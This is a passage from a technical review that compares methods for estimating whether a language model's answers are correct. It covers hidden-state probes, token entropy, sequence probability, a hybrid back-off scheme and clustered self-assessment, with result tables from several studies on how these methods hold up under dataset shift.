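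When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, plain inputs did best, with an average AUROC of 0.83 for hidden states averaged over tokens and layers, 0.82 for the last token's final hidden state and 0.81 for attention weights. More elaborate inputs rarely improved on these. On Qwen3-8B, the probes reached most of their performance with 128 to 256 labelled answers, and further labels brought modest gains. Labelling a few hundred answers from the new domain may therefore be a better use of effort than trying to make a probe transfer to it.

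Srey and colleagues then moved each Qwen3-8B probe to other datasets, some with the same question format and some with a different one:

| Input to the probe (AUROC) | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last token's final hidden state | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention weights | 0.77 | 0.53 |
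| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Average of the top token probabilities | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Token entropy | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Raw activations transferred well between datasets with the same format and badly between formats. The lookback ratio, which compares attention to the question with attention to the answer so far, fell from first place to near chance. A yes-or-no prompt with a long passage and a multiple-choice prompt produce different attention patterns regardless of whether the answer is right.

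Internal variance lost almost nothing. It consists of only three numbers for each answer. The first measures how much the hidden state's direction varies between layers:

circular variance = 1 − ‖average over layers of h̄ₗ/‖h̄ₗ‖‖

where h̄ₗ is the hidden state at layer l, averaged over the answer's tokens. If two layers point the same way it is 0, if they are at right angles it is 0.29, and if they are opposite it is 1. The second number is the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix between layers, divided by the number of layers. For two layers with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 the determinant is 0.19, and with a correlation of 0.1 it is 0.99, so it grows as the layers become less alike. The third number is the average token entropy.

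A probe with only three inputs can learn little about the peculiarities of a question format. The result is strongest on Qwen3-8B. On Gemma-3-12B, the compressed inputs also held up better across formats, but the ranking of individual inputs changed substantially, so a developer can't assume that internal variance will be the best input on another model.

Probes usually ranked errors less well when the prompt required one sentence of reasoning before the answer than when the model answered directly, even though the model's accuracy didn't fall. Longer reasoning restored part of the probes' lost ranking performance.

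### Do token probabilities transfer or not?

The two studies seem to contradict each other about how well probabilities work. In ProbeDrift, probes fail to beat sequence probability after a shift. In the factorised study, average token probability has an AUROC of 0.57, and entropy does worse than chance.

The main reason is that Srey and colleagues put these scores through a trained probe too. When a linear probe has a single input, training affects the ranking only by determining whether high values indicate a right answer or a wrong one. If entropy has an AUROC of 0.65 with the correct sign, it has 0.35 with the wrong one. Training sometimes did produce the wrong sign. Srey and colleagues found that probes on circular variance could rank the same answers in nearly opposite orders when trained on different datasets. A fixed formula avoids this problem because its sign is chosen in advance.

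Their probability score is also an average rather than a product, so like perplexity it can hide a single low-probability token. An answer with one token at probability 0.2 and four at 1 has a higher average than an answer with five tokens at 0.8 (0.84 against 0.80), but a lower product (0.20 against 0.33).

A further experiment used the probability scores without training. Srey and colleagues had three models write about people, cities, films and other subjects, and used a language model to split the texts into single factual claims. They compared probes trained on the seven question sets, probes trained on 256 claims from biographies, and scores that need no training. These are average AUROCs over eight domains that neither kind of probe had trained on:

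| Score | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on question sets | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on biography claims | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Internal-variance probe, trained on question sets | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Entropy, which needs no training, matched or beat every probe in the table. Its lead over the hidden-state probes was 0.01 to 0.02 on Gemma and 0.06 to 0.11 on the other two models. This result agrees with ProbeDrift. On Qwen3-8B, the probe trained on biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on other biographical claims, so most of its advantage disappeared when the subject changed. The standard errors are about 0.01, and GPT-5.4-Mini graded the eight domains without reference documents, so small differences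 in the table are unreliable.

The experiment also suggests scoring long text one claim at a time. Fixed scores were near chance on whole long answers in ProbeDrift, but here they worked moderately well on individual claims. A long answer can contain both true and false statements, and a single score can't show which are which. However, the two experiments used different texts and graders, so splitting answers into claims may not account for all of the improvement.

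The probes didn't need the activations of the model that wrote the text. When the smaller Qwen3-4B read claims written by Qwen3-8B, an internal-variance probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.68 for the same probe type on Qwen3-8B's own activations. A developer could therefore try this method on a closed model's output. The result also means that part of what these probes detect is in the text itself, as with Kirin's logic puzzles.

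### Are larger probes better?

Srey and colleagues found that linear probes were competitive, and that a network with a hidden layer or a small convolutional network generally made transfer worse. Stacey and colleagues reported almost the reverse, that linear probes can be the least robust. Their detailed figures, averaged over Llama and Gemma, resolve most of the conflict:

| Probe on middle-layer hidden states (PRR) | Same dataset | Nine mixed datasets | Three datasets, other task |
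|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, exact solution with a penalty on large weights | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Two-layer network | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Four-layer network (SAPLMA) | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Five-layer network | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The linear probes that perform poorly were fitted with the exact least-squares formula. With several thousand inputs and only 1,800 examples, the solution can reproduce every training grade, including the wrong ones. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps and usually stops before that point. Srey and colleagues trained all their probes with gradient descent and stopped when performance on held-out answers no longer improved, so their linear probes correspond to those in the third row, which do about as well as the networks after a change of task.

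ProbeDrift and the factorised study disagree slightly, since larger probes do about as well as smaller ones under shift in the first and worse in the second. The factorised study trained each probe on fewer than 1,000 examples from a single dataset, which makes a larger network more likely to overfit. Larger probes did not clearly help on new data in either study, and how a probe is fitted matters more than its size.

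The studies also appear to disagree about AlignScore. Stacey and colleagues found that it ranked pairs of answers to SciQ, a set of science questions, much as a human did. Srey and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 to convert its scores to right-or-wrong labels, and found that these agreed with a human on only 60% of SciQ answers, compared with 94% for a language model judge. A score can rank better answers above worse ones even when a cutoff mislabels most of the good answers. Developers who need binary labels should choose the cutoff using hand-checked answers, or use a judge model.

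### Falling back on sequence probability

Since probes do better on familiar short answers and sequence probability does better on unfamiliar ones, a system could switch between them. Stacey and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this, called Hybrid Back-Off:

1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from the input's hidden state to the probe's training data.
2. Rank this distance among the distances of the N training examples, and divide the rank by N + 1. The result, R, is near 0 for a typical input and near 1 for an unusual one.
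3. Give sequence probability a weight of R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The SAPLMA probe gets the remaining weight.
4. Replace each score with its rank among all test inputs, and take the weighted sum.

For an input with R = 0.2, sequence probability has a weight of 0.7 and the probe has a weight of 0.3. If the input is more uncertain than 40% of the test set by sequence probability and 90% by the probe, its combined uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. If R were 0.5 or more, the probe would have no effect and the combined uncertainty would be 0.4.

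The probe's influence is small even on familiar data. There R should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of the inputs ignore the probe, and its average weight is about an eighth. Nevertheless, the combination beat both of its parts on familiar short answers:

| Test (PRR) | Sequence probability | Same dataset | Nine mixed datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
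|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, Llama | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Short answers, Gemma | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Long answers, Llama | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Long answers, Gemma | −0.10 | 0.03 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.10 |

In the three most unfamiliar settings on short answers, the method equals sequence probability, because nearly every input is far enough from the training data to switch the probe off. The method therefore helps only on familiar and nearly familiar inputs, and it did slightly worse on Gemma with mixed training sets. SciQ was the validation set for choosing between two versions of the method, but excluding it from the average hardly changes the Llama results.

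The earlier HUQ hybrids instead used sequence probability alone on familiar inputs and brought in the trained estimate on unfamiliar ones, where ProbeDrift shows trained estimates are least reliable. This probably explains why HUQ-SATMD fell to −0.14 in one setting.

On long answers, Hybrid Back-Off is worse than the probe alone. On familiar long answers, SAPLMA had a PRR of 0.32 on both models, while the hybrid had 0.20 on one and 0.03 on the other because it shifted weight to a fixed score that was no better than chance. The method relies on the fixed score being a safe fallback, which a developer has to check for each kind of answer.

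A probe's output and a sequence probability are on different scales, so the method converts both to ranks, which requires having all the test answers. A system that must decide on one answer at a time could instead rank each score against stored scores from earlier use, as CANARY does with validation images. On shifted data, though, most new scores might rank near one end of the stored ones, and the weighted sum would then behave differently than it did in the experiments.

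### Predicting the success rate for a question

Probes can also estimate, before the model answers, how often it would get a question right. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "capability calibration" for agreement between a confidence score and this success rate. They measure it with the average of (s − μ)², a version of the Brier score, where s is the confidence score and μ is the share of correct answers among 100 sampled per question.

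The usual Brier score compares s with the correctness of one sampled answer, which adds an unavoidable penalty of μ(1 − μ). If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, a score of 0.7 is perfect by the capability measure but has an expected loss of 0.21 when compared with single answers. Like P(IK), a success rate can't distinguish between answers to the same question, but it helps decide how many attempts to make. With k independent attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ. A question with a success rate of 0.3 therefore has a 76% chance of being solved in four tries, so giving up after one failed attempt may be a mistake.

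Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states at the end of the question and compared them with the confidence that a model stated when asked. They also recalibrated the stated confidence on labelled questions with isotonic regression. These are some of the results, where lower is better:

| Model | Score | TriviaQA | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Probe | 0.110 | 0.037 | 0.107 |
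| | Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.063 | 0.267 |
| | Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.184 | 0.050 | 0.121 |
| Qwen3-8B | Probe | 0.116 | 0.047 | 0.157 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.246 | 0.098 | 0.272 |
| | Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.166 | 0.082 | 0.135 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.103 | 0.022 | 0.146 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.120 | 0.019 | 0.107 |
| | Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.090 |

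The probe was the best method on all seven datasets for Olmo, on five for Qwen3-8B and on none for gpt-oss-20b. Even unadjusted stated confidence beat the probe on five datasets for gpt-oss-20b, but it did worse than a random number on three for Qwen3-8B. Whether a trained estimator is worth having therefore depends on how good the model's stated confidence is. Three models are too few to tell whether size, training or something else made the difference. The probe still has the advantage of needing less computation than generating one token, whereas stated confidence requires the model to write a reply.

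### Larger models and a shift between question sets

The largest model in ProbeDrift has 9 billion parameters, and the largest in the factorised study has 12 billion. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, tested fixed scores on seven models with up to 32 billion. The three sizes of Qwen2.5 allow a comparison within one family:

| Score (AUROC) | Question set | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
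|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | TriviaQA | 0.890 | 0.882 | 0.883 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.776 | 0.747 | 0.763 |
| Probability of "True" | TriviaQA | 0.832 | 0.868 | 0.890 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| Clustered self-assessment | TriviaQA | 0.927 | 0.936 | 0.940 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.846 | 0.837 | 0.850 |

Sequence probability ranked answers about as well on the largest model as on the smallest. The probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is right improved with size and overtook sequence probability at 32 billion parameters. It isn't always better, though. On Gemma-3-27B it scored 0.789 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.883 for sequence probability.

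Cao and colleagues propose clustered self-assessment, which samples eight more answers, groups them by meaning, and gives the model a multiple-choice question with one answer from each group and a "None of the above" option. The confidence score is the probability of the original answer's option. It needs no labelled answers, so it is a fixed score, but it takes much more computation than sequence probability. Two extra samples were enough for most of the gain, with an AUROC of 0.933 on TriviaQA for the largest model.

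In the same work, Cao and colleagues tested probes under shift on Qwen2.5-32B. They trained logistic regressions on hidden states from 70% of their TriviaQA questions, then tested them on the rest and on Natural Questions. One probe was trained on correctness labels, one to predict semantic entropy, and others to predict the clustered self-assessment score. On TriviaQA, a probe trained to predict the exact value of that score had about the same Brier score as the correctness probe. On Natural Questions, it did substantially better than both the correctness probe and the semantic entropy probe, although it was trained without correctness labels.

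One possible explanation is that a probe trained on correctness labels learns which TriviaQA topics the model knows, while the model's assessment of its own answers depends less on the topic. The Brier score also penalises poor calibration, so the correctness probe may have scored worse because error rates differ between the two question sets, even if it ranked answers just as well. Both sets consist of short factual questions, which makes this one of the milder shifts in ProbeDrift's terms, and the comparison didn't include sequence probability. Still, the result suggests that a developer without labels for the new data could train a probe to imitate a good fixed score and avoid sampling at every question.
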